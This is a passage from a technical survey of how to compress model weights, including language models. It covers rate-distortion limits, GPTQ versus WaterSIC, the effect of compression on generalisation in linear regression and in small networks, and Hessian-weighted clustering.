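At a distortion of 0.4, each weight contributes 0.2. The first input has 16 times the variance of the second, so the first weight needs a squared error 16 times smaller, which takes exactly two more bits than the second weight needs. Giving both weights equal precision uses more than one extra bit in total, mostly on the second weight, which hardly affects the output.

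The second weight can contribute at most 0.25 to the distortion, and it reaches that limit when the total distortion is 0.5. At a total of 0.6, the second weight gets no bits and the first can contribute at most 0.35. The optimal allocation therefore prunes a weight whose possible effect on the output is smaller than μ.

A compressor can also send a coarse description first and refine it later without increasing the total number of bits. Babaoglu, Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks*, prove this for independent Gaussian weights of equal variance under the same distortion measure. In the example, a sender can transmit 1.76 bits for a distortion of 0.6, then 0.56 more to reduce it to 0.4. The total is 2.32 bits, the same as for reaching 0.4 in one step. In theory, one stored model can therefore serve devices that need different levels of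 precision.

### Large layers, GPTQ and WaterSIC

The inputs to a layer of a language model are strongly correlated. If the weights are independent Gaussians with a common variance σ_W², this makes little difference to the theory. One can rotate the coordinates to the principal axes of the inputs, the directions along which they are uncorrelated. The rotated weights are still independent Gaussians, so water-filling applies with λ_i as the variance along axis i. When the distortion is small enough for every direction to get some bits, the lowest possible distortion per weight is

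σ_W² · |Σ_X|^(1/n) · 2^(−2R),

where R is the number of bits per weight and Σ_X is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Its determinant |Σ_X| is the product of the variances along the axes, so |Σ_X|^(1/n) is their geometric mean. Equal precision gives the same formula with the arithmetic mean, which is never smaller. In the two-weight example, the means are 1 and 2.125, and the difference is ½ log₂ 2.125, or 0.54 bits per weight.

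Practical methods round the weights to a grid in the original coordinates. Rounding each weight to the nearest grid point is not optimal when inputs are correlated, because an error in one weight can offset an error in another. If two inputs always rise and fall together, for example, a change in one weight can make up for an error in the other. Finding the best combination of rounded weights is NP-hard, so practical methods approximate it. GPTQ, which Finzi and colleagues used to round the Pythia models, rounds the weights one input at a time, adjusting those not yet rounded to cancel as much of each error as it can.

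The error left after cancellation depends on v_i, the variance of the part of input i that the remaining inputs do not predict. With grid spacing α_i, the rounding error in weight i is uniformly distributed over an interval of width α_i, so weight i contributes α_i²v_i/12 to the distortion.

GPTQ uses the same spacing for all weights. Lifar and colleagues show that, with entropy coding (such as arithmetic coding), its distortion per weight is then about

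(2πe/12) · σ_W² · (arithmetic mean of the v_i) · 2^(−2R).

Their own method, WaterSIC, makes the spacing inversely proportional to √v_i, so that every weight contributes equally to the distortion, as in water-filling. The distortion then depends on the geometric mean of the v_i instead of the arithmetic mean. The product of the v_i is exactly |Σ_X|, whatever the coordinates, so WaterSIC's distortion is 2πe/12, or 1.42, times the theoretical limit. Offsetting this factor takes an extra ½ log₂ 1.42, or 0.255, bits per weight. The factor arises because rounding numbers one at a time leaves errors that fill a box, whereas the errors of an ideal code fill a ball.

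GPTQ needs the same 0.255 extra bits per weight, plus half the logarithm of the ratio between the two means, and this ratio has no upper limit. For two uncorrelated inputs with variances t and 1/t, the logarithmic term adds 0.54 bits per weight when t is 4 and 2.8 bits when t is 100. Lifar and colleagues prove both results in the limit of small distortion and many output units, so the 0.255-bit figure is not guaranteed to hold at 1 or 2 bits per weight.

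The comparison also depends on the coordinates. GPTQ does worst when the coordinates are the principal axes, because there are then no correlations to exploit. If we rotate the inputs of the two-weight example by 45 degrees, v_1 and v_2 become 2.125 and 0.47, and GPTQ's excess rate falls from 0.54 to 0.19 bits per weight. WaterSIC's distortion stays the same. A random rotation generated from a seed adds almost nothing to the length of the description.

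In *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II*, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026) calculated how many extra bits the layers of Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, would need, using the covariances of the layers' inputs on Wikipedia text. With a random rotation, GPTQ came within about 0.1 bit of WaterSIC, depending on the type of layer, so it was roughly 0.35 bits above the theoretical limit. The difference between GPTQ and WaterSIC was larger without the rotation, which suggests that the model's own coordinates lie closer to the principal axes than random ones do. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy suspect that Adam, the usual training algorithm, causes this.

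GPTQ could therefore fall arbitrarily far behind on an unfavourable covariance matrix, but a rotated version does not do so on this model. The calculation assumes Gaussian weights and high rates, and it excludes layers with singular covariance matrices. Nobody has yet worked out how far GPTQ can fall behind in the worst case after a random rotation.

### Results on language models

Lifar and colleagues tested the methods on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They report perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the log loss in bits per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In the table, GPTQ includes entropy coding, and its rate is within 0.1 bit of the figure shown. The fine-tuned version of WaterSIC keeps the rounded integers fixed and trains only the scale factors, one for each row and column of a weight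 matrix.

| Model | Perplexity before compression | Bits per weight | GPTQ | WaterSIC | WaterSIC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.76 | 2 | 86.80 | 16.19 | 13.59 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.76 | 3 | 13.99 | 10.57 | 10.45 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.76 | 4 | 10.66 | 9.92 | 9.91 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.14 | 2 | 22.79 | 8.93 | 8.06 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.14 | 3 | 8.57 | 6.65 | 6.60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.14 | 4 | 6.74 | 6.26 | 6.25 |
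| Qwen3-8B | 9.73 | 2.125 | 13.97 | 11.37 | 10.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.73 | 3.125 | 10.34 | 10.03 | 9.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.73 | 4.125 | 9.81 | 9.79 | 9.67 |

On both Llama models, WaterSIC at 3 bits per weight does slightly better than GPTQ at 4. On Qwen3-8B, the two methods are almost equal at about 4 bits, and WaterSIC is better only at lower rates. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, WaterSIC at 2 bits raises the perplexity from 2.86 to 6.96.

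Unequal precision explains only part of this advantage. The full version of WaterSIC also corrects for errors in earlier layers, gives more weight to tokens that receive much attention, and shrinks the rounded values slightly, which matters at low rates. Lifar and colleagues list no rotation among the settings of their GPTQ runs. A one-bit difference is therefore compatible with Ordentlich and Polyanskiy's 0.1-bit figure, which applies to rotated GPTQ at high rates and reflects only the difference in grid spacings.

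The allocation is uneven in practice. In one matrix of Llama-3.2-1B compressed to about 2 bits per weight, the weights on one input get 4.5 bits each, while the average over all inputs is 1.9.

The rates for both methods are entropies, not file sizes. When Lifar and colleagues compressed 14 rounded matrices with Zstandard, an ordinary file compressor, the files were 1% to 7% larger than the entropy. A code-length bound would have to use the file size. Decoding is also slow. According to Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, undoing the entropy coding on a graphics processor takes about ten times as long as loading the uncompressed weights.

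### One model instead of many

Gao and colleagues define the rate by imagining infinitely many models whose weights are drawn from the same distribution. The sender transmits the codebook (the list of possible compressed weights) only once, so the number of bits it adds per model approaches zero. They acknowledge that a real user compresses one model, whose weights have no distribution, and they treat the theory as a source of intuition for that case.

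A limit on average distortion also allows large errors in individual models. At a total distortion of 0.6, the optimal code for the two-weight example drops the second weight. If that weight is 2, dropping it adds 0.25 × 2², or 1, to the distortion. For about 12% of models, the dropped weight alone pushes the distortion above 0.6.

When a single model is being compressed, its weights w are known, so Gao and colleagues minimise Σ λ_i(w_i − ŵ_i)² for those weights. For pruning, this means removing the weights with the smallest λ_iw_i². Suppose the two weights are 1 and 1.5. Pruning by size would remove the first and cause a distortion of 4, while removing the second would cause a distortion of only 0.56. Gao and colleagues extend this approach to nonlinear models by approximation.

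The averaging is less of a problem for large models, because one long vector contains many weights to average over. Harbuzova, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Price of metric universality in vector quantization is at most 0.11 bit*, prove that a code for a single vector of n independent Gaussian weights can come close to the water-filling limit. The extra rate per weight is of order √(log n/n). For 4,096 weights, this is about 0.05 bits times a constant that they do not specify.

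This still assumes that the weights look like independent Gaussian draws. Lifar and colleagues checked the distribution of weights in Llama-2-7B. For most types of weight matrix, the cumulative distribution differed from the best-fitting Gaussian by less than one percentage point, but two types used in attention had heavier tails. Babaoglu and colleagues also found heavier tails, and they rotate the weights before compression to bring the distribution closer to a Gaussian. Neither check tests independence, because a matrix can have a Gaussian histogram even if many of its rows are identical.

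The rate–distortion function gives a lower limit on description length only for weights with no further structure, so it is not a lower limit for any particular trained model. The requential code of Qiu and colleagues describes a trained student model exactly in about one bit per weight. For Gaussian weights and uncorrelated, equally important inputs, one bit per weight can at best reduce the distortion to a quarter of the output variance, and no finite number of bits can remove it entirely. The two results are consistent because the student's weights are the output of a short program, not random draws.

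### Sending the principal axes

The ideal code works along the principal axes of the inputs, so decoding requires those axes. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, specifying them takes about 8.4 million numbers. If the layer also has 4,096 outputs, it has 16.8 million weights, so describing the axes takes the same order of bits as describing the weights. For a single output unit with 4,096 weights, the axes would take about 2,000 times as many bits as the weights at the same precision.

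WaterSIC avoids this overhead because it works in the original coordinates. Its decoder needs only one scale factor for each input and one for each output. At 16 bits each, these add less than 0.01 bits per weight for a layer of this size. They would add much more per weight in a layer with only a few outputs, because each input factor would be shared by fewer weights.

Harbuzova and colleagues show that, in principle, the decoder needs no information about the inputs. They draw a codebook of random Gaussian vectors before seeing the weights or the inputs. An encoder that knows Σ_X then chooses one overall scale and picks the vector that changes the output least. The vector has to match the weights well only in the important directions, and with so many random vectors, one will do so wherever those directions point. A single codebook comes within 0.11 bits per weight of the water-filling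 limit for every possible covariance matrix. For a long vector in which half the inputs have variance 4 and half have variance 0.25, the rate is 1.20 bits per weight instead of 1.16, at the same distortion per weight as in the first row of the two-weight table.

In theory, the result also answers the objection that the codebook itself takes bits to describe. A codebook fixed in advance adds nothing to the code length, just like the random matrices of Arora and colleagues. But for 4,096 weights at 2 bits each, the codebook contains 2^8,192 vectors, far too many to store or search, and the proof does not provide a practical substitute. A regular grid cannot take its place, because Harbuzova and colleagues show that every fixed grid loses at least 0.254 bits per weight on some covariance matrix.

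### Fidelity and error on new data

The results so far limit how closely a compressed model can reproduce the original model's outputs. The formula does not include the correct answers. If the original model fitted pure noise, a compressed version with low distortion will reproduce that noise, and it needs as many bits as a compressed version of a good model with the same distribution of weights.

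A small distortion D keeps the errors of the original and compressed models close. On data with the same input distribution, their root-mean-square errors differ by at most √D, which is 0.63 for a distortion of 0.4. The compressed model may be better or worse by this amount, depending on how the original was trained. A guarantee about the population risk still requires a code-length bound.

Fidelity also depends on which inputs we measure it on, because the bits go to the directions that matter for the text used to estimate Σ_X. Lifar and colleagues estimated Σ_X from the training part of WikiText-2. Compressing Llama-3.2-1B to 2 bits per weight then raised its perplexity from 9.73 to 16.19 on WikiText-2, but from 12.77 to 37.73 on C4, a collection of web pages. When they estimated Σ_X from a broader mixture of texts, the compressed model's perplexity was 27.43 on WikiText-2 and 30.33 on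 C4.

The most accurate compressed version of Qwen3-8B in the table predicts WikiText-2 slightly better than the original does, with a perplexity of 9.67 compared with 9.73, although the rounding can only have made it a less exact copy. The improvement is probably due to the fine-tuning, which used other articles from the same collection. On C4, the compressed model is slightly worse than the original, with a perplexity of 13.49 compared with 13.30.

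## Choosing how far to compress a linear regression

If a model has overfitted, some of the detail in its weights fits noise in the training set, so a coarser copy may do better on new data than a faithful one. Population risk is empirical risk plus the generalisation gap, so compression lowers it only when the gap falls by more than the empirical risk rises.

*Information-Theoretic Understanding of Population Risk Improvement with Model Compression* (Bu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) expresses both changes in terms of the rate. The longer journal version, *Population Risk Improvement with Model Compression* (2021), works through the theory for least-squares regression, where we know the exact gap and can check the bound against it.

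### One rate, two effects

A compressor turns the trained weights W into Ŵ without using the training set S again. The data-processing inequality then limits I(S;Ŵ) to at most I(S;W) and at most the rate R = I(W;Ŵ). Only the second limit is useful for least squares, because the weights are continuous and I(S;W) is infinite. With R in nats, the Xu–Raginsky bound limits the expected generalisation gap of Ŵ to at most √(2σ²R/n), where σ is the sub-Gaussian constant of the loss.

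The distortion in this theory is the empirical risk of Ŵ minus the empirical risk of W. It cannot be negative if training has found the minimum. Because it leaves out the gap, it also avoids the circularity in the lossy bounds of Sefidgaran and colleagues. Let D(R) be the lowest expected distortion at rate R. Then the best compressor at that rate satisfies

E[population risk of Ŵ] − E[empirical risk of W] ≤ √(2σ²R/n) + D(R).

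As the rate increases, the first term grows and the second shrinks, so an intermediate rate may give the lowest total. *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* describes a similar trade-off for random subspaces, where a smaller subspace reduces the information term but moves the weights further from their trained values.

The theorem compares guarantees, so the model with the better guarantee may not be the better model. *Population Risk Improvement with Model Compression* acknowledges that proving an improvement in general would require a matching lower bound, which looks hard to find. The generalisation gap, the distortion and their sum may each be smallest for a different code.

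### Least squares with 50 weights

In the regression example, each target is w*ᵀx plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, where w* is the vector of true weights. The input x has d = 50 uncorrelated Gaussian features, each with variance 1. The training set has n = 80 examples, and the loss is the squared error.

Fitting 50 weights removes 50 of the 80 dimensions of the training noise from the residuals, so the expected empirical risk is 1 − 50/80, or 0.375. The fitted weights scatter around w* with an average variance of 1/(n − d − 1) = 1/29 each. On a new example, these errors add 50/29 to the noise variance of 1, so the expected population risk is about 2.72. The expected gap is therefore exactly 50/29 + 50/80, or about 2.35. A perfect compressor could lower the population risk from 2.72 to 1.

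The gap term of the bound needs some adjustment, because a squared error can be arbitrarily large and is not sub-Gaussian. For fixed weights ŵ, the prediction error on a new example is Gaussian with variance v = 1 + ‖ŵ − w*‖². An upper bound on the gap only has to rule out losses that fall far below their mean by luck. Since losses cannot be negative, this is easier, and for negative λ

ln E[exp(λ(loss − mean loss))] ≤ v²λ².

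This is the sub-Gaussian condition with σ² = 2v², so the gap term becomes 2v√(R/n). The value of v has to be large enough for every weight vector the compressor might return. If C is the largest squared distance from any of them to w*, then v = 1 + C. So v is at least 1, and at v = 1 the gap term is 2√(R/80).

For the distortion term, the empirical risk is exactly quadratic around its minimum. The rise is therefore the average of ((Ŵ − W)ᵀx)² over the training inputs. Suppose we replace those inputs by new ones. Each weight is then a random number with variance 1/29, all weights matter equally, and water-filling gives each the same number of bits. The total distortion is

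D(R) ≈ (50/29) · e^(−2R/50).

Bu and colleagues prove that this expression is an upper bound on D(R). Their proof uses an idealised code, called the oracle, which returns

Ŵ = (1 − a)W + aw* + Gaussian noise, with a = nD/d,

where D is the target distortion. The proof actually gives a sharper formula, d/(n + (n − d − 1)(e^(2R/d) − 1)), but the stated result drops a negative term inside a logarithm.

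The paper does not evaluate the sum of the two terms for this example. The table is a new calculation from the paper's formulas, with v = 1 throughout.

| Rate (nats) | Bits per weight | Gap term | Distortion, simplified | Sum | Distortion, sharper | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.724 | 1.724 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.500 | 1.412 | 1.912 | 0.579 | 1.079 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 1.000 | 0.775 | 1.775 | 0.433 | 1.433 |
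| 31 | 0.89 | 1.245 | 0.499 | 1.744 | 0.331 | 1.576 |
| 100 | 2.89 | 2.236 | 0.032 | 2.268 | 0.031 | 2.267 |

Even with the smallest possible constant, the bound is lowest when nothing is sent. With the simplified formula, the sum dips to 1.74 at about 31 nats, which is still above its value of 1.72 at rate zero. With the sharper formula, every extra nat makes the guarantee worse.

The oracle is centred on the true weights w*, so a receiver who gets no bits returns w*, which no trained model can beat. Any bits sent would only describe W − w*, the error that least squares made on this particular sample, so there is no reason to send them. At rate zero the bound guarantees a population risk of at most 0.375 + 1.724 = 2.10, an improvement on 2.72 for the original, but the code that achieves this already contains the true weights.

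In practice, we must choose the code's centre c before seeing the data. Sending nothing then gives a population risk of 1 + ‖c − w*‖², which is lower than that of least squares only if ‖c − w*‖² is less than 1.72. Ridge regression pulls the weights towards zero, so its benefit similarly depends on how close the true weights w* are to zero.

Setting v = 1 also makes the sum too low at positive rates, because it is correct only for a compressor that always returns w*. If some of the possible weight vectors lie at a squared distance of 1 from w*, the gap term doubles. At 31 nats the sum is then 2.99, well above the original's exact 2.35. The oracle adds Gaussian noise, so its outputs can be arbitrarily far from w* and C is infinite. Strictly speaking, the two terms therefore do not apply to the same code at any positive rate, although the paper's corollary adds them.

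### Training inputs and new inputs

The distortion at rate zero is exactly 0.625. A receiver with no information can do no better than w*, whose expected empirical risk is 1, and subtracting the least-squares risk of 0.375 leaves 0.625. The simplified formula gives 1.724 because it measures the same difference in weights on new inputs. Least squares makes its largest errors in directions where the training inputs hardly vary, so these errors have little effect on its predictions for the training set.

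The journal version also derives an approximate lower limit on the rate by treating the training inputs as if they had the population's covariance. It justifies this for n > d/ε², where n is the number of examples, d is the number of weights and ε is the error in the covariance. The paper's own example has 50 weights and 80 examples, so ε must exceed 0.79, which makes the approximation far too crude for that example.

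A compressor that measures distortion on a small sample of inputs can exploit such directions too. George and Saab (2026), in *Generalization behavior of OPTQ and the role of regularization*, study this for GPTQ, which they call OPTQ. GPTQ keeps the error small on a calibration set, and in a small set some of the correlations between inputs are accidental. The usual remedy is to add λ‖r‖² to the squared error that GPTQ minimises, where r is the difference between the rounded and original weights. Suppose there are N weights and m independent calibration inputs, none longer than B, and λ is above 2B² ln(N/ε). Then, with probability at least 1 − ε,

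E[(rᵀx)²] ≤ (calibration error + λ‖r‖²/m) / (1 − √(2B² ln(N/ε)/λ)).

The calibration error is the average of (rᵀx)² over the calibration inputs. The inequality holds for every r at once, including one that the compressor produced using those inputs. If λ is four times its minimum, the denominator is 1/2. The penalty is needed because an error in a direction absent from the calibration set adds nothing to the calibration error.

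George and Saab also analyse a version of GPTQ that rounds up or down at random. With a large enough λ, its expected error exceeds that of plain rounding by at most a bounded factor, even if the new inputs come from a different distribution. Both results concern fidelity to the original weights, so they are no reason to expect a lower population risk.

### Clustering instead of the oracle

K-means clustering can compress the weights without knowing w*. It sorts them into K groups and replaces each weight with the mean of its group. Bu and colleagues compared it with the oracle in 10,000 simulated data sets, and both had smaller generalisation gaps than least squares. The distortion of k-means was far above the theoretical D(R), but with few clusters its population risk was lower than that of the uncompressed model, and two clusters worked best.

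That last result depends on w*. *Population Risk Improvement with Model Compression* states that the simulation used true weights that two cluster centres can approximate well. In the extreme case, 25 of the true weights share one value and the other 25 share another, far from the first. Each centre then averages away most of the noise in its group, and the population risk is 1 + 2/29, or about 1.07. If the true weights are instead independent draws from a Gaussian of variance 1, two clusters destroy most of the differences between them and the population risk is about 20. The simulation therefore shows that compression can lower the population risk of a regression if the code suits the true weights, but not how often this happens.

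The paper also understates the rate of k-means. In motivating its clustering method, it bounds I(W;Ŵ) by log₂ K, the number of bits in one weight's label. With d weights, the labels can take up to d log₂ K bits, and the receiver also needs the K centres. For 50 weights in two clusters, the labels take up to 50 bits instead of 1. Two centres at 32 bits each bring the total to 114 bits, or 79 nats. Even with v = 1, the gap term is 1.99, compared with 0.19 at a rate of one bit. If the centres are not rounded, the rate is infinite, because they are continuous functions of W.

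This slip means that the bound cannot be used to choose K. It does not affect the clustering method, which takes K as given and chooses only the centres. It also does not affect the reported file sizes, because their formula counts the labels and the centres separately.

The discussion so far covers rounding after training. Rounding during training has other effects. *Learning under Quantization for High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) analyses them for stochastic gradient descent. In its bounds on excess risk, rounding the data distorts the covariance of the inputs, while rounding the weights, activations or gradients amplifies noise throughout training.

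### Hessian-weighted k-means

Ordinary k-means treats an error in any weight as equally harmful. Choi, El-Khamy and Lee (2016), in *Towards the Limit of Network Quantization*, derived a better measure from a Taylor expansion of the training loss. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the leading term is quadratic. Keeping only the diagonal entries h_i of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) gives

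rise in training loss ≈ ½ Σ h_i(w_i − ŵ_i)².

For linear regression with uncorrelated inputs, h_i is twice the variance of input i, so this weighting agrees with the one in the rate–distortion formula for linear models. Hessian-weighted k-means minimises the weighted sum by alternating between assigning weights to centres and moving each centre to the weighted mean of its cluster, where sensitive weights count for more. Since h_i is comparable across layers, the method can cluster a whole network at once instead of setting a separate precision for each layer.

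Choi and colleagues dropped the Hessian's off-diagonal terms because computing the full matrix requires too much computation. They conjecture that the resulting loss is small but did not test this. GPTQ, by contrast, gets its advantage from those terms.

They tested the method on pruned networks, fine-tuned the centres afterwards, and used Huffman coding, which gives common values shorter strings. The table shows how many times smaller each network became. Within each column, accuracy varied by at most 0.16 percentage points.

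| Method | LeNet (MNIST) | 32-layer ResNet (CIFAR-10) | AlexNet (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 44.6 | 18.3 | 30.5 |
| Hessian-weighted k-means | 47.2 | 20.5 | 33.7 |
| Evenly spaced levels | 51.3 | 22.2 | 40.7 |

For AlexNet, the square root of a running average of squared gradients, which the Adam optimiser computes anyway, replaced the Hessian. Weighting improves on plain k-means in every case, but evenly spaced levels do better still. K-means minimises distortion for a given number of clusters but does not account for how often each cluster occurs, which determines the length of a Huffman code. When every label takes the same number of bits, Hessian-weighted k-means is the best of these methods. *SqueezeLLM* (2023) applies the same idea to language models, approximating the Hessian with Fisher information estimated from sample data.

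The ResNet also shows why people suspected that compression improves accuracy. It scored 92.58% before quantisation and 92.68% after quantisation to evenly spaced levels. But that difference is ten images in a test set of 10,000, and the compressed version had been fine-tuned.

If the compressor computes the Hessian terms h_i from the training examples, the data-processing inequality no longer applies. Computing them from a separate set of examples would solve this. The set need not be large, since Choi and colleagues got almost the same results from 1,000 examples as from 50,000.

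### Penalising the spread of the centres

Bu and colleagues modify Hessian-weighted k-means to reduce the gap term as well as the distortion. For a fixed number of clusters, the remaining quantity to control is C, the largest squared distance from a possible output to w*. Since w* is unknown, they penalise the distance between the two centres that are furthest apart:

Σ h_i(w_i − ŵ_i)² + β · (largest distance between two centres)².

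At each step, the penalty pulls this pair together. If the sensitivities h_i in one of the two clusters add up to β, that cluster's centre moves halfway from its weighted mean to the other centre. The penalty is only a rough substitute for C, because the centres can be close together but all far from the true weights. For a neural network, no theorem relates the spread of the centres to the sub-Gaussian constant either. The value of β has to come from cross-validation, which requires held-out labels.

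### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Bu and colleagues tested both versions on a three-layer fully connected network for MNIST and a network with five convolutional and three linear layers for CIFAR-10. They averaged each experiment over 50 models, each with its own random initialisation and its own subset of the training images (10% for MNIST and 20% for CIFAR-10). Small training sets cause more overfitting, so there is more for compression to reduce.

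On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, clustering raised the training loss and lowered the generalisation gap, and the loss on new images fell overall. In one MNIST plot, this held for compressed models larger than about 6% of the original size. The penalty on spread, with β = 50 for MNIST and 25 for CIFAR-10, reduced the loss on new images further. Increasing β on MNIST with seven clusters lowered the gap and raised the training loss, as intended. Clustering the weights in pairs instead of singly made a modest difference.

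These results are in log loss, and the error rate can move the other way. An example run in wgao9's *Weight Quantization*, the code repository for the paper, reports both measures for MNIST networks trained on 10% of the data. The run uses plain k-means with 2 bits per weight, which compresses the networks to 5.9% of their original size.

| Measure | Before compression | After compression |
|---|---|---|
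| Training log loss | 0.015 | 0.060 |
| Validation log loss | 0.321 | 0.260 |
| Gap in log loss | 0.305 | 0.199 |
| Training error | 0.44% | 1.61% |
| Validation error | 5.32% | 7.14% |
| Gap in error rate | 4.88 points | 5.53 points |

In log loss, the gap falls by 0.106 and the training loss rises by 0.045, a net improvement of 0.061. In error rate, both the training error and the gap increase, and the compressed networks misclassify about a third more new images than the originals.

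Plain k-means uses only the weights, so compression cannot have loosened the bound on the gap, yet the gap in error rate grew. Compression can therefore tighten the bound while the gap grows, just as it can reduce the gap while raising the population risk.

The disagreement is probably due to the network's confidence. A network that fits a small training set almost perfectly tends to give its predictions probabilities close to 1, and the log loss is very high when such a prediction is wrong. Rounding the weights probably makes the predictions less confident, which lowers the log loss even as the network makes more mistakes. Dividing all the class scores by a constant greater than 1 would also lower confidence, without changing which class scores highest. The experiments do not include that comparison, so they cannot separate the benefit of discarding information from that of lower confidence.

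Compression is much less able to improve large language models in this way. A model that sees each token only once has almost no generalisation gap to reduce, so when rounding raises the training loss, the loss on new text rises by almost as much. The size of that rise also depends on how the model was trained. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) followed SmolLM3, an open language model, through its training run. As the learning rate decayed, the validation loss kept falling, but the error caused by 4-bit rounding rose faster than at any earlier stage.

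## Rate–distortion analysis of nonlinear models

The squared change in a linear model's output is exactly quadratic in the changes to its weights. In a nonlinear model, such as a neural network, this holds only approximately and only for small changes. Some nonlinear models behave almost like linear ones once they have enough data, and a simple formula then gives the number of useful bits per weight.

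### Rounding to 1/√n

A model is regular if different parameter values always give different predictions and every small change in the parameters changes the predictions in proportion. Logistic regression is an example, as long as its inputs don't duplicate one another. With n training examples, random variation between samples shifts each fitted parameter by about 1/√n, so digits beyond that precision are mostly noise.

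To find the best precision, suppose that each parameter lies in an interval of length 1, in units where an error of e in one parameter raises the log loss by e²/2 nats per example. Rounding to a grid with spacing h leaves a mean squared error of h²/12. This lengthens the code for all n labels by nh²/24 nats per parameter, while describing the parameter takes ln(1/h) nats. The total is smallest when h = √(12/n), where rounding adds half a nat per parameter to the label code. Since h is proportional to 1/√n, k parameters take (k/2) ln n nats plus a term that does not grow with n. This is a classical result in minimum description length theory and the starting point for *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025).

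With k = 50 parameters and n = 10,000 examples, a spacing of 1/√n leaves 100 possible values for each parameter. Each parameter takes 6.64 bits, so the full description takes 332 bits, or 230 nats. For a loss between 0 and 1, the code-length bound limits the generalisation gap to about 0.11 with 95% confidence. If each parameter's range were ten times as wide, the limit would be 0.13.

Classical statistics gives a much smaller number. If the true distribution belongs to the model family, each fitted parameter has an error variance of 1/n and adds 1/(2n) to the expected log loss on new data. The excess over the best possible loss is therefore k/(2n), or 0.0025 nats.

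Part of the difference comes from the square root in the code-length bound. That bound compares a model's loss on the sample with its loss on new data, and this comparison has sampling noise of order 1/√n even for a model fixed in advance. The classical formula avoids this noise because it compares the fitted model with the best one, both on new data. Without the square root, the bound would be 230/10,000, or 0.023.

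The remaining factor of 9.2 is ln n. With a prequential code for the labels, the excess loss after i examples is about k/(2i), which sums to about (k/2) ln n over all n examples. Dividing the code length by n gives the average excess over the training run, whereas 0.0025 is the excess at the end.

The two figures also apply to different losses. The limit of 0.11 is for a bounded loss, such as the error rate, and holds for any data distribution. The figure of 0.0025 is an average in log loss and assumes a correct model and a large sample. Converting it to an error rate with Pinsker's inequality brings back a square root. An excess of 0.0025 nats allows predicted class probabilities to be wrong by 0.035 on average, which with two classes could raise the error rate by up to 7 percentage points.

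### The weight-importance matrix

Gao and colleagues extend their linear analysis to networks by assuming that compression changes the weights only slightly. The output then changes by about (ŵ − w)ᵀ∇f(x), where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The expected squared change is approximately

(w − ŵ)ᵀ I_w (w − ŵ), with I_w = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ].

For a linear model, the weight-importance matrix I_w is the covariance matrix of the inputs. For a classifier, distortion is the KL divergence between the two models' class probabilities, and I_w has the same form except that the squared gradient of each class probability is divided by that probability. Computing I_w requires inputs but no labels.

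The optimal code for Gaussian linear models suggests two conditions for compressing a single network:

- **Orthogonality:** ŵᵀ I_w (w − ŵ) = 0, so the error is uncorrelated with the compressed model's output.
- **Minimum distortion:** (w − ŵ)ᵀ I_w (w − ŵ) is as small as the chosen type of compressor allows.

When I_w is diagonal, pruning always satisfies orthogonality, because it either keeps a weight unchanged or sets it to zero. Clustering satisfies it when every cluster centre is optimal.

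The paper's exact theorem is for f(x) = ReLU(wᵀx), which equals wᵀx when that is positive and zero otherwise. This model is a single unit with no output weights, although the paper describes it as a one-hidden-layer network. The inputs must be uncorrelated, zero-mean Gaussians. According to the theorem, compressed weights that meet both conditions also minimise the true squared error.

The theorem is correct for pruning. The error of a pruned unit depends only on how much of the variance of wᵀx it retains, so the pruning rule for linear models is still the best one. But the theorem is false for quantisation. Suppose that w = (1, −1), both inputs have variance 1, and the compressor must replace both weights with one shared value c. The two conditions select c = 0, which gives an error of 1. But c = 1/π gives an error of 1 − 1/π², or 0.90, because it brings the average output closer to the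 original's. The proof wrongly applies a formula for vectors of length 1 to weights of any length.

Gao and colleagues also tested the approach on larger networks, a three-layer network for MNIST and an eight-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They kept only the diagonal of I_w to save computation and did not retrain after compression. Weighting by importance gave a lower validation log loss than treating all weights as equally important, for both pruning and clustering and at every compression ratio. It also gave higher accuracy in most cases.

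When Gao and colleagues also used the training labels, weighting by squared gradients or by second derivatives of the loss improved on the unweighted method, and combining the two worked best overall. The comparison somewhat favours the weighted methods because they had extra settings to tune. For example, the MNIST network's predictions were so confident that its gradients were mostly close to zero, so they softened the predictions by the amount that gave the best accuracy.

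The approximation can fail when weights change a lot, as they often do in pruning. One example is the model f(x) = w₁w₂x with both weights equal to 1 and an input of variance 1.

| Change | True distortion | Approximation | Diagonal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both weights | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Double w₁ and halve w₂ | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Once the first weight is removed, removing the second has no effect, but the approximate distortion still increases. The opposite error occurs when both weights start at zero, because the gradient is then zero and the approximate distortion stays at zero however much the weights change.

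### When the best compressed model contains zeros

Isik, Weissman and No (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning*, avoid the linear approximation by using an upper bound on the change in output. For a fully connected network with ReLU or similar activations, the largest change over all inputs of norm at most 1 is at most

(sum over layers of ‖w − ŵ‖/‖w‖) × (product over layers of ‖w‖),

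provided that compression does not increase the norm of any layer. The product does not depend on the compressor, so they divide each layer's weights by its norm and define distortion as the average absolute change in these normalised weights. The bound holds for changes of any size but, like the early generalisation bounds that multiply layer norms together, it can be extremely loose.

The analysis assumes that the weights follow a Laplacian distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. If the average absolute weight is a, the lowest rate for distortion D is log₂(a/D) bits per weight. Reaching this rate requires a fraction (D/a)² of the compressed weights to be exactly zero.

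| Distortion as a share of a | Bits per weight | Weights equal to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 1% |
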